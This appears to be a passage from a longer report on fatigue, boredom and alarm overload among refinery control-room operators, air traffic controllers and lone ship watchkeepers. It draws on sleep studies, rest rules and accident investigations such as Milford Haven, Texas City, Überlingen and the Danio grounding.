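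Before EEMUA published its guide in 1999, HSE paid for a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. In *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997), Bransby and Jenkinson reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. In *Alarming performance* (1998), they warned that a poor alarm system can make operators miss critical events, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. HSE published the full survey in 1998. According to Human Factors 101, it concluded that the alarm problems behind the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable.

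Alarm rates do not seem to have fallen quickly. Nearly a decade later, ABB Review (2007), the magazine of a control systems manufacturer, described more than 2,000 alarms a day per operator as typical for many plants, which is about one every 43 seconds and 14 times EEMUA's benchmark. ABB also sold alarm management services, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem.

Afzal and colleagues cite observations of nuclear power plant operators in which more than half of the alarms were redundant. They also cite evidence that people absorbed in a critical task can fail to hear an important alarm. An operator may therefore miss an alarm either because most earlier alarms were worthless or because the current emergency takes up all of their attention. The first problem, often called alarm fatigue, is almost the opposite of automation complacency, because the operator has come to trust the system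 too little.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down the unit that distilled crude oil. During the morning they also shut down everything in the neighbouring cracking complex except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes what followed.

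A valve on the outlet of a process vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system and into the pipework that led to the flare, which burns off waste gas. That pipework was not built to take so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away, and exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

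HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a "barrage of alarms" that the operators faced throughout those five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, which is 25 times the threshold for a flood. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, judge it and act.

The operators most needed to notice something fairly simple, that liquid was entering a vessel and none was leaving it. But HSE found that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, so the operators would have had to piece one together from separate readings, one of which was wrong. They were also trying to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. An operator who can see only a list of alarms may well deal with them one at a time, even though the number of alarms is itself a reason to stop the plant.

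In its 1997 report on the accident, HSE recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that companies limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It also said that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. That last recommendation would help operators as well as the public by easing the burden of being the final barrier.

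### Sleep and sleepiness at the console

Accidents like this one show how alarm floods affect performance, but there is much less evidence on how the job affects operators over months and years. Alhujailli (2024), in *Assessing the Effects of Fatigue on Cognitive Performance in Shift Workers*, searched three databases for research on fatigue in petrochemical shift workers and found only eight qualifying studies. Six were from Iran, and only two were specifically about control-room operators.

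One of those two is the closest study of console staff. *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness* (Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues, 2016) tested 60 control-room operators at a large petrochemical complex in southern Iran. The operators worked seven 12-hour nights, then seven 12-hour days, then had seven days off. They took short computer tests before and after a shift and rated their sleepiness every two hours, from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

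On day shifts, average sleepiness fell from 3.1 at 7 a.m. to 2.1 by the end of the shift. On night shifts, it rose from 1.7 to a peak of 5.2 at 5 a.m. That peak is close to the midpoint of the scale, which means neither alert nor sleepy, so the average operator was not struggling to stay awake, but individual ratings varied enough that some operators must have been.

Memory test scores fell after both day and night shifts, and fell more after nights. In a test of sustained attention, operators had to press a key whenever the number 4 appeared. Wrong presses rose from 0.7 to 1.6 after night shifts and from 0.4 to 1.0 after day shifts. Operators didn't miss significantly more 4s, which is the error closest to overlooking a problem on a console. This is only slightly reassuring, because the test showed 150 numbers in about a minute and a half, whereas Mackworth's watchers had half an hour or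 more in which to get worse.

The operators slept about 7.0 hours a day when they worked day shifts and 5.8 when they worked nights. They averaged 8.3 for days and 9.0 for nights on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21 on which anything above 5 indicates poor sleep. Kazemi and colleagues excluded anyone who had a sleep disorder or took sleeping pills, so the average for all the control room's operators could be worse.

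*The Correlation Between Lighting Intensity, Eye Fatigue, Occupational Stress, and Sleep Quality* (Asadi, Torabi Gudarzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 190 control-room operators at Iran's Abadan refinery. The operators averaged 9.4 on the same sleep questionnaire and slept about six hours. Only 18 percent said they worked shifts, so night work can't explain most of the poor sleep. Second jobs might explain some of it, because 27 percent reported having one, although the researchers had meant to exclude anyone with two jobs.

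Stress at Abadan averaged 155 on a scale from 60 to 300, which the questionnaire classes as slight to moderate. The more stressed operators slept very slightly better. The correlation between stress and sleep scores was −0.15, and a high sleep score means bad sleep. This link is too weak to matter much, but Asadi and colleagues conclude that stress made operators sleep worse.

Within the stress score, operators scored 27 out of 50 for having too much work (low to medium) and 32 for a poor fit between the job and their skills (medium to severe). Almost 70 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. These results are what one would expect if educated people found that console work gave them too little to do, although a single questionnaire at one refinery can't establish that.

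### Refinery workers in the United States

The largest of these surveys, McNamara's *The Health Effects of Rotating Shiftwork in the Oil Sector* (2018), covered 384 members of the United Steelworkers union in early 2015 and did not focus on console work. Four in five were operators, a job title that covers both people who walk the plant and people who watch screens. The rest included maintenance and laboratory staff. More than 90 percent worked 12-hour shifts.

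Nearly 80 percent of respondents had sleep scores that suggested a disorder. Twenty-four percent had trouble staying awake during activities about once a month, and another 27 percent had trouble at least once a week. Respondents slept least, about 4.9 hours, just after switching between days and nights. The other Iranian study of control-room operators that Alhujailli reviewed also suggests that frequent switching is harmful. Operators in that study did better on mental tests when they worked seven nights in a row than when they worked four.

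| Study | Who took part | Method | Hours of sleep | Sleep score (above 5 is poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 60 console operators, all on 12-hour shifts | Tests and ratings across shifts | 7.0 on days, 5.8 on nights | 8.3 on days, 9.0 on nights |
| Asadi and colleagues | 190 control-room operators, few on shifts | One questionnaire | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| McNamara | 384 refinery workers, at the console or not | One questionnaire | 5.5 | 9.0 |
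| Afzal and colleagues | 3 electricity network operators | Recordings over four days | Not measured | Not measured |

The three groups have very similar sleep scores, even though the American sample included many outdoor workers. If watching a console were the main cause of bad sleep, that sample should have scored better than the two Iranian ones. The similarity points to long shifts and early starts instead, at least in the United States. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in age, country and schedule, and none of the researchers compared console operators with outside operators at the same plant.

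The American figures probably overstate the problem. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 17,000 people and advertised a study of shift work and health, so it would have attracted people who slept badly. The union also went on strike during the survey.

Many of the workers' complaints were about staffing. Those with more mandatory overtime reported more job stress, more anxiety and lower staffing, but they did not work more hours in total. The harm may therefore come more from having no say over the extra hours than from working them. In written answers, many described missing their children's activities or losing friends because they could not commit to plans. This fits Karasek's model, in which low control makes a demanding job more harmful, and has little to do with what operators see on their screens.

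### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid overflowed and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and usually slept five to six hours a night. Two lead operators had worked 33 and 37 days in a row.

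Twenty-nine such shifts total 348 hours, about twice what someone with a 40-hour week works in the same period. The board operator was also looking after three units alone, because cost cuts had removed a second board operator. This was during a start-up, one of the busiest and most dangerous times for a plant, though the workload might have been bearable in steady running.

The alarms failed in the opposite way to those at Milford Haven. As the tower overfilled, its level reading fell, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The display showed the flow into the tower and the flow out of it on separate screens. A rested operator might also have believed the reading, but tired people are more likely to fixate on one indicator and less likely to ask why liquid has been going in for hours without coming out. The board concluded that fatigue had probably contributed.

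The accident led the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, to publish fatigue guidelines in 2010. The guidelines limited people on 12-hour shifts in normal operation to 84 hours of work, or seven shifts, before a break of at least 36 hours. The 2019 edition raised the work limit to 92 hours and shortened the minimum break to 34. About 30 percent of the workers in McNamara's survey were outside the original guidelines, and they reported shorter sleep and more drowsiness than the others. But drowsiness was common in the sample even though most workers were within the guidelines, so following them is evidently not enough to keep people rested.

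### Operators who stay

Median pay for American refinery operators is close to twice that for all workers, and few other jobs that don't require a degree pay as much. The workers in the 2015 survey had an average of 21 years' experience. In a workforce that lost a fifth of its people at random every year, average service would be only about five years. Refinery workers clearly leave far less often than airport screeners, even though they sleep badly.

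Low turnover is poor evidence that the job does no harm, as with airport screeners after a raise. About a third of the workers in the survey said they needed the overtime pay.

Long tenure should reduce survivor bias in surveys, because fewer strained people resign. But operators can also leave shift work without leaving the company, which can increase it. Workers with more than 15 years of shift work slept longer than those with less (5.6 hours versus 5.2). They may have adapted, but refineries also tend to offer older workers permanent day jobs, and older workers did less overtime. As at the Canadian refinery, a fair estimate of the strain would have to include former shift workers who now work days for the same company.

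### Fewer alarms, but less strain?

Alarm redesign can greatly reduce the number of alarms. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group that works on human performance, describes a petrochemical plant with one alarm a minute, where nine alarms caused 85 percent of the activity. That rate is 1,440 a day, on the edge of a permanent flood. If engineers silenced those nine completely, about 216 a day would remain, or one every six or seven minutes, which is manageable but still above EEMUA's benchmark.

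But HPOG reports the improvement as alarm counts, which don't measure whether the operators slept better, felt less stressed or stayed longer. They would probably be less irritated, since a noise that needs no action is a nuisance. Redesign could also lower the fear of missing the one alarm that matters. It would not change mandatory overtime, early starts or the switch from days to nights, which refinery workers complained about most.

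It might not prevent floods either. The nine alarms that go off all day in steady running are often faulty or badly set, but a flood comes from hundreds of working alarms responding to one failure. To prevent floods, engineers have to suppress the alarms that follow from the first, so that when a pump stops, the operator gets an alarm for the pump but not for every flow downstream of it.

Removing useless alarms also makes a quiet shift quieter. At EEMUA's benchmark, an operator on a 12-hour night would get about 72 alarms, or one every ten minutes on average. If underload is part of the problem, having fewer alarms could make it harder to stay awake before dawn, even as it makes a crisis easier to handle. A plant could test this cheaply by asking operators to rate their sleepiness every two hours, as Kazemi and colleagues did, and comparing the ratings from a few weeks before and after the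 change.

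## Air traffic controllers in light traffic and at night

On a busy afternoon, an air traffic controller may actively direct 15 or 20 aircraft at once, talking almost without a pause. At three in the morning, the same controller may be passively monitoring two aircraft whose paths will never meet. *Comparison of controller attention decrease during different break patterns in night shifts* describes a test of 189 controllers at Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which included breaks of four or five hours in a 7.5-hour night because there was so little traffic.

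Controllers are also well paid. Their median pay in the United States was about $145,000 in 2024, nearly three times that of all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. So low pay and low status can't explain much of their strain, but their schedules might.

### Five shifts in under four days

Many American controllers have long worked a rotation called the 2-2-1, or the "rattler": two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift, each starting no later in the day than the one before. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) gives typical hours. The sleep figures in the table are averages for each type of shift, whatever day it fell on, and come from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers* (Orasanu, Parke and colleagues, 2012), a NASA study for the FAA.

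| Shift | Hours | Time off beforehand | Average sleep beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1:30 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. | Weekend | 6.9 hours |
| Tuesday | 1:30 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. | 16 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Wednesday | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 9.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Thursday | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 16 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Thursday night | 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 8 hours | 3.3 hours |

The controller works 16 of the 24 hours between seven on Thursday morning and seven on Friday morning. The eight hours between shifts have to cover two commutes, meals and family life, and they fall in the afternoon and evening, when most people find it hard to sleep. The controller then starts the quietest shift of the week on about three hours' sleep.

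Many controllers like the rotation anyway, because it leaves about 80 hours free before the next Monday shift and shares the night work among everyone. But an expert committee that reviewed controller staffing in 2014 was "astonished" that the rules still allowed it, according to Wings' *FAA air traffic controllers still at risk*.

### Sleepy controllers, slower responses

Orasanu and colleagues surveyed 3,268 air traffic staff in 2010 and followed 211 controllers at 30 facilities for two weeks. These controllers wore wrist monitors that recorded their sleep, and took a five-minute reaction test three times a shift. They slept an average of 5.8 hours a night during the working week. They responded most slowly and lapsed most often on midnight shifts.

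In the survey, 61 percent of respondents said they had caught themselves about to doze off on duty in the past year, as did 70 percent of those who regularly worked midnight shifts. Only about 19 percent of certified controllers responded, and tired controllers may have been more willing to answer. The FAA did not publish the results promptly, and Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015) reported on them nearly three years after the date on the study.

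A later European study suggests that controllers can slow down without missing much. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) tested 17 en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports. A signal appeared every three seconds for three minutes, and the controllers pressed a button each time. They took the test before a shift, during a break and after the shift, which gave 471 usable tests.

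Controllers responded more slowly after the shift than before it, and more of their responses took longer than half a second. Responses that took longer than a second, which counted as misses, were rare and did not increase significantly over the shift. Controllers felt much sleepier on evening and night shifts than on day shifts, but their average reaction times did not differ enough to rule out chance.

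Drogoul and colleagues think the controllers were giving up speed to stay accurate. That is plausible, but a task with a signal every three seconds is very different from watching an empty radar screen at night. They also compared the controllers with 36 volunteers who had been awake for 20 hours. Even before a shift, the controllers were slower than the volunteers, which Drogoul and colleagues interpret as lasting fatigue. Age may explain some of the gap, because the controllers averaged 42 years old and the volunteers 23.

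Sleeping during a night shift may help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Investigating Fatigue in Operational Nightshifts* (2024), Peukert, Sobotta and Meyer studied nights that controllers split into one period of work and one of sleep. Those who worked the second half slept less before coming in. Controllers reported high fatigue at the start and middle of the shift, in patterns that depended on which half they worked. Their sleepiness and attention depended mainly on how much time had passed.

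*COLA I Final Research Report* (Peukert, 2023) describes related tests of 12 staff at a large Swedish control tower. Night-shift staff slept for about two hours before the mid-shift test, yet felt more tired during it than when they arrived. The reaction test did not show the same pattern. A similar mismatch among 21 staff at a Swedish control centre led Peukert to suggest that controllers judge their own fatigue poorly. An employer who relies on tired controllers to ask for a break could therefore miss some who need one.

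### Boredom and monotonous traffic

Few researchers have measured controllers' boredom directly. Terenzi, Tempestini and Di Nocera (2024) did so in two small studies, of 13 and 24 controllers, reported in *Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering*. After each work session, the controllers filled in a 29-item boredom questionnaire and rated their mental workload. They also kept sleep logs and took reaction tests before and after work.

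Neither boredom nor workload differed significantly between morning, afternoon and night shifts. Controllers slept less and worse around night shifts in both studies, and in the second study their reactions slowed more over a night shift than over a day shift. This suggests that sleep loss, not boredom, makes night shifts harder. But with so few people and many missing answers, the studies could easily have missed a moderate rise in boredom.

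Controllers at a small airport reported less boredom than those at busier units. The small airport handled about 1,000 take-offs and landings in 2022, or roughly one every six hours while the tower was open, compared with one every seven minutes at the busy airport in the same study. This suggests that light traffic alone is not enough to make controllers bored. However, only four or eight of the small airport's controllers took part (the paper gives both figures). The tower also closed at night, so its staff may have been less bored because they were better rested.

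A larger study, funded by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), found a clearer link between monotony and fatigue (Vrancken, Cabon and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Fatigue Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Air Traffic Controllers*). After each work session, 216 controllers from six air traffic services rated their fatigue from 1 to 7 and ticked on a list what they had encountered during it. Fatigue scores were above 5, the threshold for critical fatigue, in 5.6 percent of duties.

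| What the controller encountered | Change in the risk of critical fatigue |
|---|---|
| Night duty, compared with day duty | +253% |
| Difficult weather | +192% |
| Monotonous traffic | +120% |
| Coordination with colleagues or other centres | +93% |
| An unexpected event | −85% |

(The paper's text gives 353 percent for night duty, but its table and the full report, EASA's *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024), both give 253.)

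A 120 percent increase on a base of 5.6 percent would bring the risk to about 12 percent, so most monotonous duties would still not leave a controller critically tired. Monotony raised the average fatigue rating by only 0.15 points. The percentages are rough, because 5.6 percent of 1,445 duties is only about 80 cases. Common-method bias may also have inflated the link between monotony and fatigue, because the same controllers reported both their fatigue and their traffic.

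Even so, heavy traffic did not significantly raise fatigue, and surprises seemed to reduce the risk of critical fatigue. Similarly, Orasanu and colleagues found that controllers who rated their workload higher had fewer lapses and reacted faster, at all times of day. Both results fit the idea of passive fatigue, in which having too little to do is itself tiring.

### Do errors cluster in light traffic?

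People in aviation often say that controllers make most of their mistakes when traffic is light, and there is some evidence for this. In *Ergonomics in air traffic control* (1990), Paul Stager and Donald Hameluck analysed Canadian investigations and found that most of the errors had happened under light or moderate workload. But controllers spend much of their time in light or moderate traffic, so they would make many of their errors then even if the risk were no higher.

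Suppose a control service records 100 errors in a year, 60 of them in light traffic.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 60 | 40 |
| Hours worked | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Aircraft handled | 3 million | 7 million |
| Errors per 100,000 hours | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| Errors per million aircraft | 20 | 5.7 |

More errors happen in light traffic overall, but a controller is less likely to make one in a given hour than in heavy traffic. An aircraft is 3.5 times as likely to be involved in an error in light traffic as in heavy traffic. The hourly rate is a better measure of how well a controller copes with a quiet night, while the rate per aircraft better reflects the risk to passengers.

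Neither rate fully accounts for how difficult the work is. Four aircraft form six pairs that could come into conflict, whereas 20 aircraft form 190. A low error rate per hour in light traffic may therefore reflect few chances to make a mistake rather than the controller's alertness.

Published figures don't settle whether controllers are more likely to make errors in light traffic. According to the National Academies, aircraft in airspace run by US en-route centres came closer together than the rules allow an average of 1,221 times a year from 2017 to 2019 and 1,026 times in 2023, a fall from 10.3 to 8.6 per million flights handled. These figures do not separate light from heavy traffic. In Europe, EASA found only 184 reported incidents related to controller fatigue from 2013 to 2022, and warned that the reports were incomplete and biased. To find out, a control service would have to match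 each error to the traffic at that moment and count the error-free hours with similar traffic.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, as night staff there commonly did when traffic was light.

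Technicians were working on the control system that night, and the radar was running in a reduced mode, without the visual warning that normally shows when two aircraft get too close. The main telephone lines were switched off and the backup line had a fault. The controller was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies. When a delayed Airbus approached the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen, he tried repeatedly to phone its tower but couldn't get through. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to call him, but couldn't get through either.

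He told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later their on-board collision warning system told them to climb, but they kept descending. The cargo plane's system had told its crew to descend as well.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that managers had tolerated single staffing at night for years. The controller was busy with the Airbus in the critical minutes, so boredom does not explain this accident. Light traffic had made it seem safe to leave one person in charge, but that left nobody to take over a workstation when several small problems coincided. Staffing a night shift for its average workload is risky, as it is in a refinery.

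In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The only controller on duty was near the end of a midnight shift and had slept for about two hours before work. US investigators mainly blamed the pilots, but a second, rested controller might have noticed that the aircraft was on the wrong runway.

### Remote towers and automation

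In a remote tower, controllers in another town watch an airport through cameras. Sweden opened the first in 2015, when staff in Sundsvall began to control traffic at Örnsköldsvik. Remote towers are attractive for small airports because one centre can serve several of them.

Ten airports as quiet as the one in the Italian-led study would together have about 27 take-offs and landings a day. A controller who handled them all over a 16-hour day would have one about every 35 minutes instead of every six hours. That might relieve boredom, but the controller would have to keep track of ten runways, and two aircraft could need attention at different airports at once. If a centre used the technology for only one quiet airport, the controller would have the same amount of traffic as before, and could lose the view from the window and the company of airport staff.

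These are guesses about how controllers would feel, because field measurements of boredom and stress from before and after a unit's move to remote control are hard to find. Such measurements are also hard to find for software that detects or resolves conflicts. EASA's researchers examined the effects future tools might have and recommended that developers take fatigue into account. If new software handles the small surprises, controllers may lose some of the events that seemed to protect them from critical fatigue. But the Zurich controller lacked a working alert when he most needed one, so giving controllers less help can't be the whole solution.

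### Training, retirement and overtime

Fully trained controllers seldom leave for another career, but in the United States many people fail during training. Roughly a third of trainees have failed at the FAA's academy in recent years, and others fail during the years of on-the-job training that follow. These failures are better evidence of how hard the skills are to learn than of whether people can tolerate quiet nights.

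Federal law makes most controllers retire at 56, and many can take a full pension earlier. The FAA used bonuses to keep nearly 400 controllers who could have retired, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026 2028*. The bonuses and heavy recruitment brought a net gain of 568 people, many of them still in training. The FAA now wants 12,563 certified controllers, and had about 11,000 in April 2026.

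Controllers who stay work far more overtime than they used to. The National Academies found that yearly overtime per person rose 126 hours, or 308 percent, between 2010 and 2024, from about five extra eight-hour shifts to about 21. Staff numbers fell 13 percent over the same period while traffic rose 4 percent, but the shortage explains only part of the overtime. At 71 facilities, overtime per person rose an average of 82 percent between 2019 and 2024 even though traffic had fallen and staffing had improved.

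The tower at Columbus, Ohio, was one of them. It scheduled as many as nine more controllers a day than the FAA thought it needed, and employees complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days. In the NASA survey, 32 percent of people on six-day schedules reported an operational error or similar event in the past year, compared with 17 percent of others. Busier or more difficult facilities may need more six-day weeks, so the longer week may not have caused the whole difference.

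Controllers worked without pay during the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025. Absences rose, and the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that 15 to 20 controllers a day were retiring or resigning, up from about four. At that pace the FAA would lose 450 to 600 controllers a month. The FAA had about as many certified controllers in April 2026 as a year earlier, so the surge was probably either brief or overstated.

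During the long shutdown of 2026, airport screeners again went without pay, but controllers, who work for the Department of Transportation, were still paid. Comparing monthly resignations in the two groups that spring could help show how much missed pay affects resignations, although the jobs are very different.

### The 2024 rest rules

In April 2024 a panel of three sleep scientists urged the FAA to end the 2-2-1 rotation, after analysing the January schedules of more than 10,000 controllers (Scientific Expert Panel on Air Traffic Controller Safety, Work Hours, and Health, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*). The FAA's head immediately ordered longer rest periods, but delayed them in May after a dispute with the controllers' union (Safety+Health, *After a delay, FAA finalizes air traffic controller rest policy*). In July the FAA and the union agreed on 10 hours off between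 shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments (FAA, 2024). The rules took effect in January 2025.

The 12-hour rule made the usual rotation impossible. A controller who finished at 3 p.m. could not start again until 3 a.m., too late for a midnight shift that began at 11 p.m. But for 2026 the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, cut the required rest before a midnight shift to ten hours, according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. In its *Member Update July 14 2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025), NATCA blamed the change on short staffing.

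Ten hours off between shifts still allows a version of the old rotation. A controller can work from 5 a.m. to 1 p.m. and return at 11 p.m. This gives two more hours for sleep in the afternoon, but the early start may shorten the previous night's sleep by the same amount. In the NASA study, controllers whose shifts began between 5:30 and 8 a.m. already woke at about 4:20 a.m.

The best evidence for longer rest predates the rules. Orasanu and colleagues found that before an early morning shift, controllers slept no longer with nine hours off than with eight, but slept longer with at least ten. This benefit appeared only later in the working week. The finding supports a ten-hour minimum before a morning shift, but doesn't show that ten hours is enough before a midnight shift.

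Fatigue rules can help controllers only if schedules follow them. The FAA found more than 4,000 violations of the older fatigue rules in schedules for 2024. If 13,000 controllers each work about 220 shifts a year, that is roughly one violation for every 700 shifts, so most schedules complied. But these were published schedules, and last-minute overtime could have added more violations. The scheduling software that most facilities used did little to prevent violations.

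No published study yet compares controllers' sleep or alertness before and after January 2025. The FAA commissioned the NASA study partly as a baseline for judging later changes, and could repeat its sleep recordings and reaction tests. The comparison would be imperfect because overtime and staffing have changed so much since 2010. Testing the same controllers under the 12-hour and ten-hour rules would have been better, but the 12-hour rule before midnight shifts lasted only about a year.

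## Officers alone on watch on ships' bridges

On many small cargo ships, only the master and the chief officer keep watch, and they take turns for as long as the ship is at sea. Air traffic controllers share their night shifts among more people. At night, one of the two officers sits on a dark bridge while the autopilot steers. The officer compares the ship's position with the planned route, checks the radar, looks out of the windows and listens to the radio. Hours can go by without another ship or a change of course.

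International rules require a proper lookout at all times. In daylight, the master may leave the officer as the only lookout if the weather, visibility and traffic allow it, but after dark a second person has to be on the bridge. Some ships leave the officer alone at night anyway.

### Six hours on, six hours off

Two officers sharing the watch usually work six hours on and six hours off, or 84 hours a week each. The *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the legal limits on seafarers' hours. A country can either cap work at 14 hours a day and 72 a week, or require at least 10 hours of rest a day and 77 a week. An 84-hour week of watches exceeds the cap on work, but it meets the rest requirement and still leaves seven hours for cargo, inspections and paperwork.

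One of the day's rest periods must also last at least six hours. An officer on this schedule gets exactly six hours off at a time, including time to eat and wash, so MAIB doubted that anyone could ever rest for the full six hours.

Project Horizon, a study funded by the European Union from 2009 to 2012, had 90 experienced seafarers work voyages on simulators in Britain and Sweden for seven days at a time. It compared six hours on and six off with four on and eight off, the other common schedule. According to MAIB, which took part in the project, watchkeepers were sleepier on six-on, six-off. They were also sleepier on longer watches and after disturbed rest, and sleepiest towards the end of the first watch of the day. After a night watch they took an average of 50 minutes to fall asleep, which leaves little more than five hours of a six-hour break, before subtracting time for meals.

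This is better evidence about schedules than accident reports are, because the researchers chose the schedules and studied people who had no accident. But six-on, six-off means 12 hours of watches a day instead of eight, so the extra work may explain part of the difference. A week in a simulator also can't show the effects of three months at sea.

Port calls make the schedule more tiring. After the cargo ship Jambo ran aground and sank off Scotland in 2003, specialists from the research company QinetiQ reconstructed the chief officer's hours. His last chance of a full night's sleep had come four nights before the accident, according to Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system*. QinetiQ warned that alternating between night work at sea and day work in port can cause fatigue, and recommended giving crews time in port to recover.

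### How the watch alarm works

A bridge watch alarm is meant to catch an officer who has fallen asleep or collapsed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, made it compulsory in June 2009 and gave existing ships several years to install one. A timer runs while the ship is under way, and the officer has to reset it before it runs out, usually by pressing a button. The master can set the timer to anything from three to 12 minutes. With the longest setting, an officer who stops responding sets off this sequence:

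| Time since the last reset | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 30 seconds | An alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or another backup officer |
| 14 minutes | An alarm sounds where other crew can hear it and help |

On a cargo ship, the last two alarms may sound together. A ship moving at eight knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles before the alarm sounds in the master's cabin. The alarm usually comes soon enough in open water but may come too late close to rocks.

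The alarm can be on, off or in automatic mode, in which it starts whenever the autopilot is steering. Only the master should be able to change the mode, with a key or a password. This safeguard fails if the key is left in the panel or if the master doesn't want the alarm. Poor installation can also stop the alarm from working. When the prawn trawler Crystal Stream hit an underwater obstruction off Scotland in June 2025, its watch alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not working, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026). The skipper was alone on watch and, according to MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026), very probably fatigued.

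Even a working alarm shows only that somebody pressed a button, not that they looked out of the window. Some newer systems reset themselves when a sensor detects movement or the officer uses other bridge equipment. They interrupt the officer less, but movement is weaker evidence of attention than pressing a button.

### Danio, 2013

Danio was an 80-metre cargo ship with a crew of six. Its master and chief officer worked six hours on and six off at sea, and the chief officer also supervised cargo in port. The ship had made ten port calls in six weeks. In March 2013 it loaded timber at Perth in Scotland and left for Belgium.

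| Time | The chief officer's work and sleep |
|---|---|
| Thursday, until 18:00 | On watch until the ship reached Perth |
| 18:00 to 23:00 | Monitored loading |
| Thursday night | Slept about five hours |
| Friday, from 06:00 | Loading resumed; the ship sailed at 17:25 |
| From about 18:00 | Slept nearly four hours |
| 23:00 | Took over the watch, alone |
| By midnight | Had probably fallen asleep |
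| Saturday, 03:30 | The ship ran aground on the Farne Islands at eight knots |

The officer on watch told investigators that he had sat down on the bridge sofa to put in eye drops, rested his head back and fallen asleep. The night was clear, and an alert officer could have seen the lighthouse for almost three hours before the ship struck.

A lookout might have woken him. A notice on the bridge named a lookout for each night watch, but the ship never used one. One of the men named was the cook, who wasn't qualified for the job.

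The watch alarm would probably have woken him too. The owners had installed a new one eight months earlier, although the law did not yet require one on a ship of that size. But it was switched off, with the key in the panel, and neither officer could remember anyone using it. In automatic mode, it would have started when the autopilot was engaged. If the chief officer had slept through the alarm on the bridge, the one in the master's cabin should have woken the master more than three hours before the grounding.

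Accurate records could have revealed the problem earlier. The crew entered their hours in a spreadsheet after working them. If a cell turned red because the total broke the rules, they changed the hours until the red disappeared. On the Thursday, the chief officer worked 17 hours, but his record showed 14, the legal maximum. Port inspectors had found falsified hours in the ship's records in 2009. The company's own audit, less than a month before the grounding, found nothing wrong.

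MAIB thought it very likely that the schedule and the frequent port work had left him with accumulated fatigue. This is plausible, but nobody had measured his sleep over those three months. He had slept nine hours in the 29 hours before the watch, which is not an extreme lack of sleep, so the explanation depends heavily on the preceding weeks of disruption. The watch had also come down to following the ship's progress on an electronic chart, and the investigators described it as "un-stimulating". Fatigue and an empty task probably both contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the accident how much each mattered.

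### What the accident counts show

MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) had described almost the same accident nine years earlier. It covered accidents from 1994 to 2003 involving merchant ships over 500 gross tons that were under way without a pilot. A third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night, and two thirds of the ships in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. A third of the night-time accidents involved a sole watchkeeper.

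The study had data on 23 ships that ran aground, 11 of them between midnight and six in the morning. Fatigue played a part in nine of those 11 cases. In eight of the nine, the ship had only two watchkeeping officers, no lookout and no watch alarm in use, and the officer was asleep while the autopilot steered.

Eleven of the 23 groundings happened between midnight and six, nearly twice the six or so expected if groundings were spread evenly round the clock. This suggests that these hours are more dangerous. But small cargo ships often load by day and sail in the evening, so more of them may be at sea at night, and darkness makes navigation harder even for a rested officer.

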